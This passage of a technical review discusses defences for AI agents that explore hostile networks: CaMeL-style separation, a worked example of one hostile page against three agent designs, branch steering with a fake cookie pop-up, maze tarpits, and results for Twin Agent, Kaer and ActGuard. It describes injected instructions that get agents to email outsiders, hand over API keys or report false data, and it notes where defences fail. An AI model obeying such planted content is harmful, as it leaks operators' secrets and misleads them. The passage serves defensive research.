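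They also found that an attack they call branch steering works despite the separation. An advertisement that imitates a cookie pop-up gets the reading model to report a pop-up, and the program then follows its prepared branch for pop-ups and clicks on the advertisement. The agent ends up on the attacker's website even though no instruction from the attacker has reached the planner. Comparing the screen with the page's underlying code stopped simple versions of the attack but not more elaborate ones.

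### One hostile page and three agents

For example, an operator asks an agent to find out which version of a program a website runs and to email the answer back. The website's owner has posted a false version number, an instruction to send the email to an outsider as well, and a notice that visitors must supply an API key to see the technical details.

The simple agent uses one model for everything, and its key is on the machine where it runs commands. The sandboxed agent is the same, except that its tools can't reach the key. The separated agent follows CaMeL's design. Its program fetches the page, has the reading model extract a version number, and emails the result to the operator.

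| | False version number | Instruction to email an outsider | Request for the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent | Gets through | Gets through if the model obeys | Gets through if the model complies |
| Sandboxed agent | Gets through | Gets through if the model obeys | Blocked |
| Separated agent | Gets through | Blocked | Blocked |

The sandbox doesn't stop the second attack because sending email is part of the agent's job. A rule allowing email only to the operator would stop it, but somebody has to think of that rule beforehand, whereas the separated agent's program fixes the recipient automatically.

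The false version number gets past all three. The separated agent reports it as it would a true one, and its labels show only that the number came from the website. A strong model in the simple agent might do better by detecting that the number doesn't fit the server's other behaviour and running another test. The separated agent runs that test only if the planner included it in advance.

### Limits on loops and spending

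Writing the program in advance partly protects an agent against mazes. CaMeL's restricted Python leaves out open-ended loops, so a program can't keep following links for as long as new ones appear. But it can still loop over a list that the environment supplies, and a tarpit like the one in Mantis can list thousands of folders.

Agents that choose each step as they go need explicit limits. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) lists patterns for agents that include rate limits and circuit breakers, which stop a program from repeatedly calling a failing service. A circuit breaker that counts errors would do little against a maze, because every page loads successfully. The agent needs a limit on the effort it spends without making progress, or on the effort it spends on each lead.

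A limit on total spending only caps the operator's loss, while a limit on each lead can also save steps for other leads. With a limit of 20 steps per lead, an agent would spend only 20 steps on the chain of 250 nested folders described earlier, instead of its whole budget of 200. But ten such trails would still use up the budget, and the agent would also abandon any real lead that needs 25 steps. The limit works best if the agent can return to abandoned leads later, starting with those that looked most promising.

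### Why exploration is harder

Some tasks can't have a fixed plan. Chow and colleagues give the example of asking an agent to find an email from the boss and do whatever it says. They cite an analysis that found no tasks like this in WebArena, a widely used set of website tasks. Good results on such tests are therefore weak evidence about exploration, where most steps depend on what the agent finds.

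The penetration-testing agent in the opening example found a password in a backup file and planned to try it on a website. A planner writing that program in advance would have to anticipate each of those finds and everything the agent might have found instead. If each of six steps has ten possible outcomes, there are $10^6$ possible routes. A program can reuse branches across many routes, but the plans still grow quickly. Foerster and colleagues' plans for ordinary computer tasks averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four on AgentDojo. About half of each plan went unused in each run.

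Complete separation can make the agent useless. Hu and colleagues tested it on SWE-bench, in which agents repair faults in real software. Their undefended agent repaired 61.2 percent of the faults. The strictly separated one repaired none, because the model that could edit the code wasn't allowed to learn anything from the reports describing the faults.

Their own design, Twin Agent, lets a little information through. An exploring agent reads the untrusted text but can't act, and it sends short hints to a second agent that can act. With hints of at most 100 characters, Twin Agent repaired 62.5 percent of the faults and resisted every standard attack. The idea is that persuading a strong model to do something harmful may take a long text, while a short hint may be enough to guide it toward a solution.

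Hu and colleagues also wrote attacks aimed at this design. The exploring agent forwarded the attacker's text every time, but the complete system carried out the harmful action in only 11 of 232 tasks. When they reran those 11 tasks five times each, the attack never worked again. Much of the remaining risk therefore seems to be random, and an attacker who can try often enough may still succeed.

The result probably overstates how well Twin Agent would work on hostile networks. In the software tests, only the fault report was untrusted, and the acting agent could read the code and see the results of its own commands. On an opponent's machine, all of that would be untrusted too. AgentDojo is a closer match because it treats every tool's output as untrusted. Twin Agent kept its overall score on those tasks and let through 0.1 percent of attacks, though its score on the chat tasks fell from 90.5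 to 66.7 percent. 100 characters is also enough for a false password or version number.

*Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) restricts the messages much further. When a step fails, the agent that attempted it can only choose a reason from a fixed list, and the planner repairs the plan with a fixed set of changes. A report chosen from 16 reasons would carry at most 4 bits of information, whereas 100 ordinary characters can carry over 600. On two versions of GPT-5.6, Kaer blocked 92.3 and 88.0 percent of attacks on its planning, compared with 35.0 and 47.8 percent for an undefended system, and it completed about 65 percent of ordinary tasks. Most of the attacks that succeeded used false results from steps reported as successful, which the restricted list does not prevent.

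A fixed list suits familiar failures, such as a missing file or a refused login, but an explorer's most valuable discoveries are often ones that nobody thought to list. *ActGuard* (2026) better accommodates such discoveries by having the agent predict which tools it might use next, then auditing any action that departs from the prediction. The agent can still change direction, but the audit has to judge whether an unexpected step is legitimate. The prediction also covers only tool names, so an agent that sends its key in an ordinary web request might not trigger an audit.

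A design can instead let the agent choose its route freely and restrict only the few actions that could do serious harm. The harness can block connections to any address outside the permitted targets, keep keys out of the sandbox, and hold the agent's findings until someone has checked them. The restriction has to be in the network or the sandbox, not in the agent's own records, where ARTEX kept it. A decoy can still waste such an agent's time and put false statements in its report. For a company that hired the agent to test its security, a false report that a server is fully patched may be worse than a stolen key, because the company can cancel the key but may never learn that the server is still vulnerable.
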